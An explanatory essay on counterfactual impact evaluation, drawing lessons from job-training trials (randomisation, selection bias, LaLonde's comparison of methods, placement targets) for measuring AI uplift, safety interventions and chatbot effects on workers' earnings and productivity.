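# Measuring the net effect of AI assistance and AI safety interventions: methods from job training evaluation

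## What counterfactual evaluation measures

Counterfactual impact evaluation is a set of methods for estimating how much an intervention changed outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose that 100 unemployed people take a training course and 70 find work within six months, while 65 of 100 similar people who never took the course find work in the same period. The gross outcome is 70 in 100, the counterfactual outcome is 65 in 100, and the net effect of the course is the difference, 5 in 100. The other 65 placements are deadweight, meaning that they would have happened anyway.

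Evaluators can count the 70 directly, but they have to estimate the 65, because it describes what would have happened to the same trainees without the training. *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation in Action* (Meroni, 2025) defines a causal effect as the difference between what one observes and what one would have observed without the policy. Evaluators of job training programmes have been looking for good ways to estimate that unobserved outcome since the 1960s. AI researchers now need the same kind of estimate to support claims that access to an AI system makes people better at some task, possibly a dangerous one, or that a safety measure makes AI less harmful.

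### Potential outcomes

The standard notation gives each person two outcomes. Y(1) is what happens to that person with the intervention, and Y(0) is what happens without it. In the example each is 1 if the person has a job after six months and 0 if not. The effect on one person, Y(1) − Y(0), is then 1 for somebody who has a job only because of the course, 0 for somebody to whom the course made no difference, and −1 for somebody who sat in a classroom while a suitable vacancy went to another applicant. The average effect is

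E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05,

where E stands for the average over the population. An average of 0.05 could mean five people helped and nobody hurt. It could also mean 35 helped and 30 hurt, and the two averages alone cannot tell these cases apart.

No one can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, follow the statistician Paul Holland in calling this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates it with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each potential outcome. A study can fill in only one cell per row, so half the table stays empty however large the study is.

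Measuring the same person before and after treatment does not solve this problem. In the textbook's example, a headache goes away after an aspirin. The person with the headache and the same person an hour later are two different units, each with a Y(1) and a Y(0), so there are four potential outcomes, of which only two are known. The headache might have gone away without the aspirin. Attributing the change to the aspirin requires assuming that the headache would otherwise have continued, and no data on that person can test this assumption.

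### Random assignment

The obvious alternative is to compare people who took the course with people who did not. That comparison mixes two things:

difference between the groups = average effect on those treated + difference in Y(0) between the groups.

The second term is selection bias. It is zero only if the two groups would have done equally well without the course, but people usually enroll or don't for a reason. Sadun (2026), in *Evaluating at Scale Under Real-World Constraints*, gives two such reasons from a large Italian training scheme: motivated people apply, and course providers pick the applicants most likely to succeed.

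A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how misleading a comparison of treated and untreated people can be. It has 500 patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with an effect of about −0.5. Patients who would have been healthy anyway gain from the treatment, and the rest lose. A "perfect doctor" knows each patient's effect and treats only those the treatment won't harm. The treated patients then come out 2.17 points better than the untreated ones, which makes a harmful treatment look very good. The expected gap is about 2.3, of which only 0.64 is real benefit to the people treated. The remaining 1.65 arises because they would have been healthier than the untreated patients even without treatment. When a "clueless doctor" assigns the same treatment by flipping a coin, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

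The coin works because the result of each flip does not depend on Y(0) or Y(1). Everyone has the same chance of being in the treatment group, so that group's average is an unbiased estimate of the whole sample's average outcome with the treatment, and the control group's average is an unbiased estimate of the whole sample's average outcome without it. Unbiased means right on average over all the assignments the coin could have produced. A single assignment can still put too many strong candidates in one group. With 100 people in each group and the job rates above, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point effect.

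Random assignment also lets evaluators judge whether chance explains a result. Athey and Imbens illustrate this with data on 445 people from a randomised evaluation of the National Supported Work programme, a US employment scheme. The 185 people in the treatment group later earned $1,790 more on average than the controls. If the programme had not affected anyone's earnings, each person would have earned the same whichever group they were assigned to. Evaluators can therefore repeatedly shuffle the "treated" and "control" labels and recompute the gap. Only 0.44% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large in either direction.

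Some people offered a place on a programme never attend, and some controls take part anyway. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone assigned to treatment and everyone assigned to control, whatever they then did. If half of those offered a course attend it and the offer does nothing for the others, the intention-to-treat effect is half the effect on those who attend. The comparison includes the no-shows because dropping them would bring back the selection that randomisation removed.

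All of this depends on two assumptions, together called the stable unit treatment value assumption. The first is that a person's outcome does not depend on who else receives the treatment. Vaccination is the classic violation. Athey and Imbens point out that job training is another, since training some unemployed people can change the prospects of others in the same labour market.

The other assumption is that the treatment is one thing, with no hidden versions that work differently. This is hard to meet with AI systems because they can change during a trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Halfway through data collection, a new model, Claude Opus 4, came out, and the researchers let participants use it. Only 11% did, with no significant effect on the results.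 The problem could be worse in longer trials, because providers also alter models without announcing it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers who run such trials, one of whom had noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. If a change reaches all participants alike, the comparison may still be valid, but it then measures the effect of exposure to a changing system over some months, not the effect of any particular model.

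### What the comparison is a comparison with

The counterfactual usually includes some other help. *Neither Easy Nor Cheap* (McConnell, Schochet and Martini, 2011) reports that about 40% of the control group in the National JTPA Study, a large US trial of job training, received employment services from another source. The trial therefore measured what the programme added to the community colleges and other courses already available. That is probably the right quantity for a government deciding whether to fund the programme, but the wrong one for somebody who wants to know whether training works at all. The same choice arises in AI trials, which measure different effects depending on whether the control group has ordinary internet search, human experts or different software.

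Evaluators classify the ways a study can mislead by type of validity, mostly following a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Internal validity is how well a study identifies a causal effect among the people it studied. External validity is how well that effect carries over to other people, settings and times. Construct validity is how well the things a study manipulates and measures match the ideas in its conclusions. For instance, a multiple-choice test about viruses may not show whether someone can grow one.

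Random assignment mainly provides internal validity. The economist Angus Deaton has argued on related grounds that randomised experiments deserve no automatic priority over other evidence. Athey and Imbens disagree. They concede that people who consent to an experiment may differ from people who refuse, but note that non-experimental studies have just as much trouble generalising and also have selection bias. Their argument seems right, but it does not address construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question".

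### How job training became a testing ground

*Designing Reliable Impact Evaluations* (Orr, Bell and Klerman, 2011) dates serious evaluation of US training programmes to the 1960s. Some of the first analysts compared trainees' earnings before and after the course. Their estimates were too high, because people tend to enter training just after losing a job, when their earnings are about to recover anyway. Analysts then turned to comparison groups of similar workers who had not enrolled.

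In the 1970s the US Department of Labor paid for many such studies, and they went badly. More than half a dozen evaluations of its main programme for disadvantaged workers, under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, used essentially the same data but produced widely different estimates, apparently because of statistical assumptions that nobody could check. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee complained that over 400 demonstration projects for young people had produced little reliable information. Around the same time, Robert LaLonde and others tested the non-experimental methods on programmes that also had randomised results, and the methods mostly failed to reproduce those results.

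An expert panel then urged the Department to randomise its evaluation of the next big programme, under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The National JTPA Study randomly assigned over 20,000 applicants at 16 sites either to the programme or to a control group. The evaluators found that the adult programmes were cost-effective but that young people got no discernible benefit. Congress kept the adult funding and cut the youth programme by 90%. The youth findings probably surprised staff, since McConnell and colleagues remark that the people who design and run programmes nearly always believe in them strongly. Evaluation specialists in the US government have since come to prefer random assignment, partly because it avoids arguments about statistical assumptions.

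Europe took up counterfactual evaluation later and pushed for it less forcefully. The European Social Fund, the EU's main employment fund, was to pay for $114 billion of services between 2007 and 2013, yet few of its evaluations measured impact. The European Commission's *Design and Commissioning of Counterfactual Impact Evaluations* (2012) gave the fund's managers practical advice on such studies, and the Commission described itself as "encouraging" member states to produce better evidence of what the fund had added. The Commission also paid for eight pilot projects. Elia, Santangelo and Schnepf (2015) drew largely administrative lessons from them: getting access to data, building up staff and contacts, and considering the evaluation's needs while carrying out the policy.

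Impact evaluation had been encouraged before the 2014–2020 funding period. For that period, the Commission required member states to evaluate the programme's impact, according to the UK government's *ESF impact evaluation*, a scoping study for England. An Italian fund for digital skills, the Fondo Repubblica Digitale, went further and funded only applicants who were willing to undergo counterfactual evaluation. But it did not randomise, which Sadun, who chaired its scientific committee, considers a real drawback. Counterfactual evaluation is still far from routine. The Centre for Research on Impact Evaluation's *Evaluation ready open call 2026* offers to evaluate one or two projects a year, with the stated aim of getting more fund managers to use these methods.

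### Uplift studies and safety interventions

An uplift study applies the same design to AI. Researchers give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, usually at random, then compare how well the two groups do a task. Uplift is the net effect of access on what people can do, relative to a stated alternative.

The word "uplift" is slightly misleading, since the effect can be zero or negative, and organisations use it inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares their usages. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, uses the word for help to people who want to cause harm. The AI developer Anthropic uses it mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining how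 to measure it. OpenAI, another developer, has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human participants. The paper also offers a template that exposes most vague claims: name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the human outcome, the alternative used for comparison and the period. A claim that does not fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence.

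A safety intervention is anything done to make AI less harmful, including training methods, output filters, access restrictions and programmes that train safety researchers. As with the 65 job seekers, the counterfactual question is what would have happened without the intervention. A filter's record of blocked attacks means little unless one knows how many of those attacks would have failed anyway. Unlike an evaluator of job training, a developer can test the same case both ways by running the same model on the same request with and without the filter. But nobody can observe the same attackers under both conditions, and they may change their approach once the filter is in place.

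Legally and commercially important decisions now draw on this kind of evidence. Paskov and colleagues list the EU's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and two US state laws, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. Developers have also voluntarily committed to tie their safeguards to risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that they test for. None of these laws or commitments specifically requires uplift studies, but many of the thresholds refer to increases in what people can do, often without specifying whether the comparison group already has some AI help.

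The evidence base is small. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts in mid-2025 and interviewed 16, who discussed 16 distinct studies. All but one were randomised trials with at least two groups. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants, whereas the JTPA trial had over 20,000. Researchers mostly recruited convenience samples through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, so the participants are not a random sample of any population.

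Nine of the studies were published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the remaining three, for proprietary or security reasons. The true share of unpublished work may well be higher, because the interviewers found some of their experts through other experts, and only one expert worked at an AI company. Published work can also lack important details. One expert complained that developers' reports on their own models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether it was a multiple-choice exam.

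## Why high success rates can hide small effects

A programme's gross outcome is its deadweight plus its net effect (70 = 65 + 5 in the earlier example), so a high placement rate can come from either part. A course in a town short of workers might place 90 of its 100 trainees without making a difference to any of them. A course for people who have been out of work for years might place only 30 of 100, but 20 of those 30 would otherwise still be unemployed. Ranking the courses by placement rate would put the first above the second, even though the second does far more good.

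Costs make the difference starker. Suppose that training costs $1,000 per person, or $100,000 for the group. With 70 placements, the cost per placement is about $1,430. But only five trainees have a job because of the course, so the cost per additional placement is $20,000. If the net effect were 2 in 100 and 70 trainees still found work, the cost per placement would stay the same, while the cost per additional placement would rise to $50,000. In general,

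cost per additional placement = cost per placement × gross outcome ÷ net effect.

The cost per additional job is the cost of the course divided by its net effect, so a small error in the net effect can change the result a lot. If an evaluator knows only that the course helps between one and three people in 100, the cost of an additional job could be anywhere from $33,000 to $100,000.

### How much job training achieves

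An effect of 2 in 100 is about what evaluators find. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, reviewed recent trials of training, wage subsidies and help with job search. Vocational training raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points among people offered a place, and only three of nine studies found a statistically significant effect. Since 15–30% of those selected usually fail to finish, the effect per person actually trained is nearer 3 in 100. The courses typically cost $500 to $1,700 per person trained, but McKenzie puts the cost per additional person employed at roughly $17,000 to $60,000. The World Bank's *The Iron Law of ALMPs*, McKenzie's short summary of the review, gives a median effect of 2 points across 22 studies of all three kinds of programme. Seventeen of the 22 found no significant effect on employment, though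 none was large enough to detect a 2-point effect reliably.

One of these trials also recorded how much applicants and staff expected the training to help. Turkey's employment agency trained about 250,000 unemployed people in 2011, and many of its courses had more applicants than places. *The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) covers 5,902 applicants to 130 courses. The agency's computer system randomly assigned each applicant to a place or to a control group. A year after the training, those assigned a place were 2 percentage points more likely to be working, a difference that chance could easily explain. Applicants had expected the training to raise their chances by 32 points, and agency staff had expected 24. The courses produced a small but statistically significant gain in formal employment in the first year, which had disappeared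 after three years.

The forecasts were probably so far off because staff see graduates who have found work but rarely see the rejected applicants who have found work too. People with no programme to defend can also overestimate effects. When researchers presented a Jordanian wage subsidy trial to development economists, the economists guessed on average that the subsidy would raise employment by 10 percentage points after it ended, while the trial's estimate was 2.8 points.

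McKenzie thinks the training results are roughly what one should expect from such short courses. An extra year of schooling raises earnings by about 10% on average worldwide, so three months of training might add 3–7%. On this view, the courses mostly worked as well as other education does, and people had expected too much from them.

Most of the studies in McKenzie's review measured outcomes 12 to 18 months after training, which may be too early to show the full effect. In *What Works?* (2015), Card, Kluve and Weber combined over 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that average effects were close to zero in the short run but more positive two or three years after completion. The gains were larger for programmes that build skills, for women and for the long-term unemployed. McKenzie's evidence fits this only partly. Effects faded in three cases, including Turkey, although some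 participants in Colombia and elsewhere had lasting gains in formal employment. None of the training trials in his review that formally compared the sexes found significantly larger effects for women. The two reviews cover different sets of programmes, so both may be right, but a planner can't assume that a small early effect will grow.

Some programmes have done much better. McKenzie cites a US sectoral programme, which trained people for industries where employers were looking for workers and raised incomes by 14% after two years. In Bangladesh, a subsidy of about the price of a bus ticket led people to migrate for seasonal work, and household consumption rose by 30–35% during the hungry season. Both programmes moved people towards existing demand for labour, whereas ordinary courses are based on the assumption that people are out of work because they lack a skill. McKenzie warns that sectoral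 programmes are complex and need experienced providers, so a copy might raise incomes by less.

### Placement targets and benchmark scores

Running a randomised trial at every training centre would be expensive and slow, so governments often judge centres by job placements instead. The US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act set performance standards based on how participants were doing when they left, or within a few months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that such incentives may distort what centres do. The system they describe did not include an estimate of how participants would have done without the programme, even in the short run.

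One possible distortion is cream skimming, which means choosing the people most likely to succeed. Suppose a centre has one place left and two applicants. Anna has an 80% chance of finding a job without the course and an 82% chance with it. For Ben, the chances are 20% and 35%. A centre with a placement target has reason to choose Anna, although the course would raise her chance by only 2 percentage points and Ben's by 15.

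Heckman and colleagues found that centres responded to the standards, and that the short-run measures were only weakly related to the programme's long-run effects. Sometimes better scores went with smaller effects. One possible reason is that a trainee who goes on from the course to college has no job yet and so counts as a failure. Measuring employment and wages somewhat later did not fix the problem.

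However, they also found that cream skimming had little effect on the programme's efficiency. If people's chances of finding work barely predict how much training would help them, choosing those most likely to find work produces about the same total benefit as choosing at random. It still changes who gets help, and Ben may never get a place. The economists Barnow and Smith write that an ideal system would reward effects on earnings. To do that, a government would need a credible comparison group for each centre.

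Benchmark scores raise the same problem for uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of questions about laboratory methods. It can add little if novices with a search engine would get 85% right, but it might help them a great deal if they would get only 10%, and its score is the same in both cases. A benchmark made up of questions with well-documented answers could be especially misleading, since novices could probably answer those by searching.

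A course that places 30 people in 100 can't have helped more than 30 of them find work, so its placement rate sets an upper limit on its net effect. A benchmark score sets no such limit on uplift, because a person working with a mediocre model may solve problems that neither could solve alone. A high score doesn't guarantee any uplift either, since novices may ask the wrong question or misunderstand a correct answer.

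### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

Figures on AI use at work are also mostly gross outcomes, and many are impressive. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations, chosen because chatbots should matter most in them, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and only 6% prohibited it. Where employers encouraged use and also provided training and a company chatbot, 93% of workers had used one at work, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

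The researchers then linked the survey to monthly administrative records of earnings and hours. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more. Both groups of users had already earned that much more before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the whole difference was due to selection. Comparing only earnings after the release could have wrongly credited it to chatbots.

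To remove it, Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in users' earnings − change in non-users' earnings.

Subtracting each group's earlier earnings from its later earnings removes any fixed gap between the groups. The method assumes that, without chatbots, earnings in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. But users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the main estimates adjust for that trend.

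The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), ruled out effects above 1%, so the revised result is somewhat less precise but supports the same conclusion. The researchers found no effect on earnings even among daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day. They also found none in any single occupation, although those estimates are much less precise.

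Occupation was the only administrative outcome that changed. By December 2024, chatbot users worked more hours in their newest occupation than non-users, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. Chatbots may help people enter new fields, or people who have just changed fields may find chatbots especially useful. Earnings grew 12 points faster for those who switched than for Danish workers in general, but most of those workers presumably stayed in the same occupation, so the comparison doesn't show what chatbots added.

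### Why faster tasks need not raise earnings

Experiments have found large productivity gains from chatbots on particular tasks. The Danish result doesn't refute them, partly because a large gain on one task can save only a small share of the working week. If a chatbot cuts drafting time by 40%, and drafting takes a tenth of the week, the saving is 4% of the week. The 2025 version of the Danish study put average time savings at 3%.

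In the survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, so there is little reason to expect recorded hours to fall. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

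Pay also depends on employers. Humlum and Vestergaard attributed the small effects partly to weak pass-through, meaning little of the productivity gain reached wages. Some workers may have overestimated how much time they saved, too.

The study is good evidence against large effects on pay but much weaker evidence about productivity. Suppose that a 3% time saving made people 3% more productive. If employers had raised pay by the full 3%, the researchers would probably have detected it. If employers had raised pay by half that, the 1.5% increase would have been within the margin of error. The researchers also could not check whether firms that adopted chatbots were producing more, because they had company accounts only up to 2022.

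### Why an early null may not last

One possible explanation is what economists call the productivity J-curve. When a major technology arrives, firms first spend time training staff and reorganising work, and measured gains come later. Danish workers were doing this kind of work, as fitting chatbots into the workplace made up 26% of their new AI-related tasks. But the J-curve is hard to confirm this early, because a technology that was never going to raise earnings would look much the same after two years.

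Newer data give some reason to doubt that this stability will last. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They projected each firm's employment from its path in 2021 and 2022, then compared how far adopters and non-adopters departed from their projections. Relative to non-adopters, adopters were about 6% below their projected employment after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, mostly because they hired less. Wages did not respond, and total employment in the economy had barely changed.

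This is hard to reconcile with Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workplaces encouraging chatbot use had no change in total hours greater than 2% by December 2024. The extra year of data can't fully explain the difference, because the central bank's gap was already about 6% around then. But the studies define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in 11 occupations about their employers' policies in late 2024, so their adopters include many workplaces that started later, while Bonin and colleagues looked only at firms that started in 2023.

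The 11% calls for caution too. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it, since a firm may decide to use AI and to hire less as parts of the same strategy. The gap also widens roughly in a straight line, as it would if the projected trends were slightly wrong. Adopters and non-adopters both matched their projections before 2023, but this is only mildly reassuring because the researchers fitted the projections to those years.

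Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to track 22- to 25-year-olds in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). In June 2026, this group's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones, which together produce the 19% gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). How much of the gap is due to AI therefore depends heavily on whether the exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the others without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and note that the gap shrinks when they account for education.

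Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers in several exposed occupations, but it did not come mainly from firms that had adopted chatbots. Even on the most pessimistic reading of their estimates, those firms could account for only 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in the share of jobs held by early-career workers. Their data stop at the end of 2024, so they can't show what caused the later widening in the American figures.

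### Ratios and percentage points

A rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase, or three percentage points, but neither figure is much use without the baseline. In one Indian trial in McKenzie's review, women offered a tailoring course earned 95.7% more than the control group. The difference was $2.40 a month, because few of the women were likely to be working and their earnings were very low. But the course cost only $13 per person, which the extra earnings would cover in about six months if they lasted.

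For a decision about a possible harm, the percentage points matter more than the ratio, but only together with the size of the harm:

expected additional harm = number of attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × harm per success,

where p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI and p₁ is the chance with it. Suppose that AI raises the chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. That is only 0.03 percentage points, but it adds 300 expected deaths per attempt. For a $100 fraud, the same fourfold increase adds three cents.

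Ratios are more useful than percentage-point differences for applying an experiment's result to a real attack. Suppose an attack requires several steps and a study can test only one of them, on which AI raises the success rate from 1% to 4%. If the attacker's chance of completing all the other steps is q, the chance of overall success rises from 0.01q to 0.04q. This is a fourfold increase for any value of q, but calculating the increase in percentage points requires knowing q. If q is 1%, the three-point increase on the tested step becomes an overall increase of 0.03 points. This method fails if AI also helps with the other steps, or if attackers who manage the tested step are unusually good at the rest. Ratios are also unreliable in small trials. In a control group of 100 people, a 1% success rate means that one person succeeded, and if that person had failed, the ratio would be undefined.

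The number of attempts also matters when one success is enough for a catastrophe. If ten people try independently, raising each person's chance of success from 1% to 4% raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 34%. With 100 people, the same change raises it from 63% to 98%, a much smaller relative increase, although a 63% chance would already be intolerable.

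## Choosing the comparison group and what it may use

Ratios and percentage points both depend on p₀, the success rate without AI, which nobody can observe for people who had AI. Evaluators have to estimate it from the same people at an earlier date, from other people, or from what the people who had AI think would have happened without it. Any of these estimates can be badly wrong. Even with a good comparison group, the measured effect depends on what other help the group's members can get, which now often includes AI.

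### The dip before enrolment

A before-and-after comparison uses people's own past as the counterfactual:

before-and-after change = effect of the programme + change that would have happened anyway.

In job training the second term is usually positive, because people tend to sign up when their earnings are unusually low. Sometimes the admission rules guarantee this. The National Supported Work programme, which gave disadvantaged people a temporary job with counselling, accepted women on welfare only if they were unemployed and had worked for at most three of the previous six months. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, reports that, in 1982 dollars, these women earned an average of about $870 two years before the programme and about $390 the year before it, while men's earnings fell from about $2,900 to $1,500. Economists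 call this drop before the programme Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s.

The programme assigned places at random, so the control group's earnings show how much recovery to expect without it. Women who got a place earned $895 in 1975 and $4,670 in 1979, a rise of $3,775. Women in the control group earned $877 in 1975 and $3,819 in 1979, a rise of $2,942. About 78% of the trainees' gain would therefore have happened anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look more than four times as effective as it was.

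The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a company normally gets 100 complaints a week, a faulty product pushes the number to 150, and the company installs a chatbot in response. If complaints then return to 100, an evaluator using a before-and-after comparison would credit the chatbot with a one-third reduction, even if the chatbot did nothing. A developer who adds a filter just after a wave of attacks could make the same mistake.

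### LaLonde's test

The usual remedy is to compare trainees with similar people who never enrolled. LaLonde tested how well this works, using the randomised trial's results as a benchmark. In the trial, the programme had raised women's earnings by $851 in 1979 and men's by $886 in 1978. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He then applied the statistical methods that economists used at the time to evaluate training programmes. If the methods worked, their estimates should have been close to the benchmark.

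The table gives some of the results for women. The first column of figures simply compares earnings in 1979. The second uses difference-in-differences, the method Humlum and Vestergaard applied to Danish chatbot users. The third adjusts for 1975 earnings and the other characteristics LaLonde could observe, such as age and schooling.

| Comparison group | Gap in 1979 earnings | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for observed characteristics |
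|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | $851 | $833 | $854 |
| PSID: female household heads | −$3,357 | $3,097 | $1,664 |
| CPS: women of working age | −$3,363 | $3,578 | $536 |
| PSID: on welfare in 1975, not working in 1976 | $3,057 | $3,145 | $2,919 |

The method hardly matters with the randomised controls, but with the CPS women the programme appears either to lower trainees' earnings by over $3,000 a year or to raise them by over $3,000 a year, depending on the method. The simple gap is negative because the CPS women earned much more to begin with, about $7,800 in 1975. Difference-in-differences removes that gap, but it assumes that the trainees' and the CPS women's earnings would have grown by the same amount without the programme. That assumption fails badly here, because the CPS women's earnings grew by only $233 between 1975 and 1979, while those of the randomised controls, who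 were recovering from the dip, grew by $2,942.

The results for men were just as erratic. In 1978, trainees earned about $15,600 less than the PSID men and about $8,900 less than the CPS men. Comparing earnings growth instead gives estimated gains of about $420 and $1,710, roughly half and twice the true effect.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because that group looks like a good match. These women had been on welfare and out of work, and their 1975 earnings were within $80 of the trainees'. All three methods also give an effect of about $3,000. An analyst without the trial results would probably have trusted that figure, which is more than three times the benchmark.

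Heckman and Smith offer a likely explanation in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*. Using data from another randomised trial of job training, they found that changes in labour force status (whether someone is employed, looking for work or neither) predict enrolment better than changes in earnings do. Two women with no earnings look identical in an earnings record, but one may have just lost a job and be looking for another, while the other is caring for a relative and not looking. The first is more likely to enrol and more likely to find work without training. When Heckman and Smith matched people on their estimated probability of taking part, selection bias fell substantially.

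The benchmark is also an estimate, with a standard error of about $300 for women, so the trial result is consistent with a true effect of $536, the adjusted CPS figure. Some of the non-experimental estimates were close enough to the benchmark that they could be right, but there was no way to tell which ones from the survey data.

### Four decades of better methods

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reanalyzes LaLonde's data with modern methods. These methods need two conditions. The first is overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the treated group also appears in the comparison group. LaLonde's survey groups fell far short of this. Among the PSID men, 87% were married and average 1975 earnings were about $19,000, compared with 17% and $3,000 among the trainees. A regression can still produce an estimate from such data, but it extrapolates from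 men who were very unlike the trainees.

Researchers now check overlap with the propensity score, a person's estimated probability of being in the treated group given characteristics such as age, education and earnings history. They can drop people whose scores have no counterpart in the other group, then match or reweight the rest.

The other condition, unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same observed characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done without it. If determination leads people both to enrol and to find jobs, and the data don't record determination, this condition fails however large the sample is.

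In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to get close to the trial's result, which suggested that better methods had solved LaLonde's problem. They used 445 of LaLonde's men, the same sample in which Athey and Imbens found a gain of about $1,790. Imbens and Xu applied a range of newer methods to this sample. All the estimates were positive and several were close to the benchmark when the CPS was the comparison group, but they ranged from $4 to $2,420 with the PSID.

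Improving overlap brought the methods' estimates closer together, but it didn't always make them accurate. After Imbens and Xu trimmed and matched the PSID sample, only 80 of the 185 trainees remained. The experimental estimate for these 80 was just $306, so dropping the other trainees had changed the effect being estimated as well as the comparison group. The non-experimental estimates were all negative, although too imprecise to differ significantly from $306.

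Imbens and Xu therefore recommend placebo tests, in which researchers estimate the "effect" of a treatment on something it cannot have affected, such as the 1975 earnings of men who entered the programme in 1976 or later. With the randomised controls, the estimated effect on 1975 earnings was close to zero. With either survey group, every method produced a large negative estimate, even after trimming. The good CPS results were probably due to luck, and Imbens and Xu warn that they may have given researchers false confidence.

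Some non-experimental data do pass. In a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, Imbens and Xu found strong support for unconfoundedness when they examined how prize size affected later earnings. The survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, so they had much more to adjust for and test against. But a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. LaLonde's closely matched comparison group of PSID women would have passed a test on 1975 earnings, with a gap of only $77, and still produced the wrong estimate.

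Humlum and Vestergaard checked the earnings of users and non-users from before ChatGPT existed. This was in effect a placebo test, and the simple comparison of the two groups failed it. Anyone comparing people who adopt an AI tool with people who don't should look for similar data from before the tool was available. For a selective programme, comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out can also help.

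### Asking people what AI changed

Asking people how they would have done without help is much cheaper, but it is the weakest comparison because respondents can only imagine the counterfactual. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked such beliefs against a randomised trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

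The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers randomly decided, with equal odds, whether to allow AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025. They reported how long each task took and usually recorded their screens.

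Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38%.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown may have been minor, but a 20% speed-up is well outside that range. By chance, the AI group also got slightly harder tasks, so the researchers used the developers' own forecasts of difficulty to adjust the raw 34% difference in average times.

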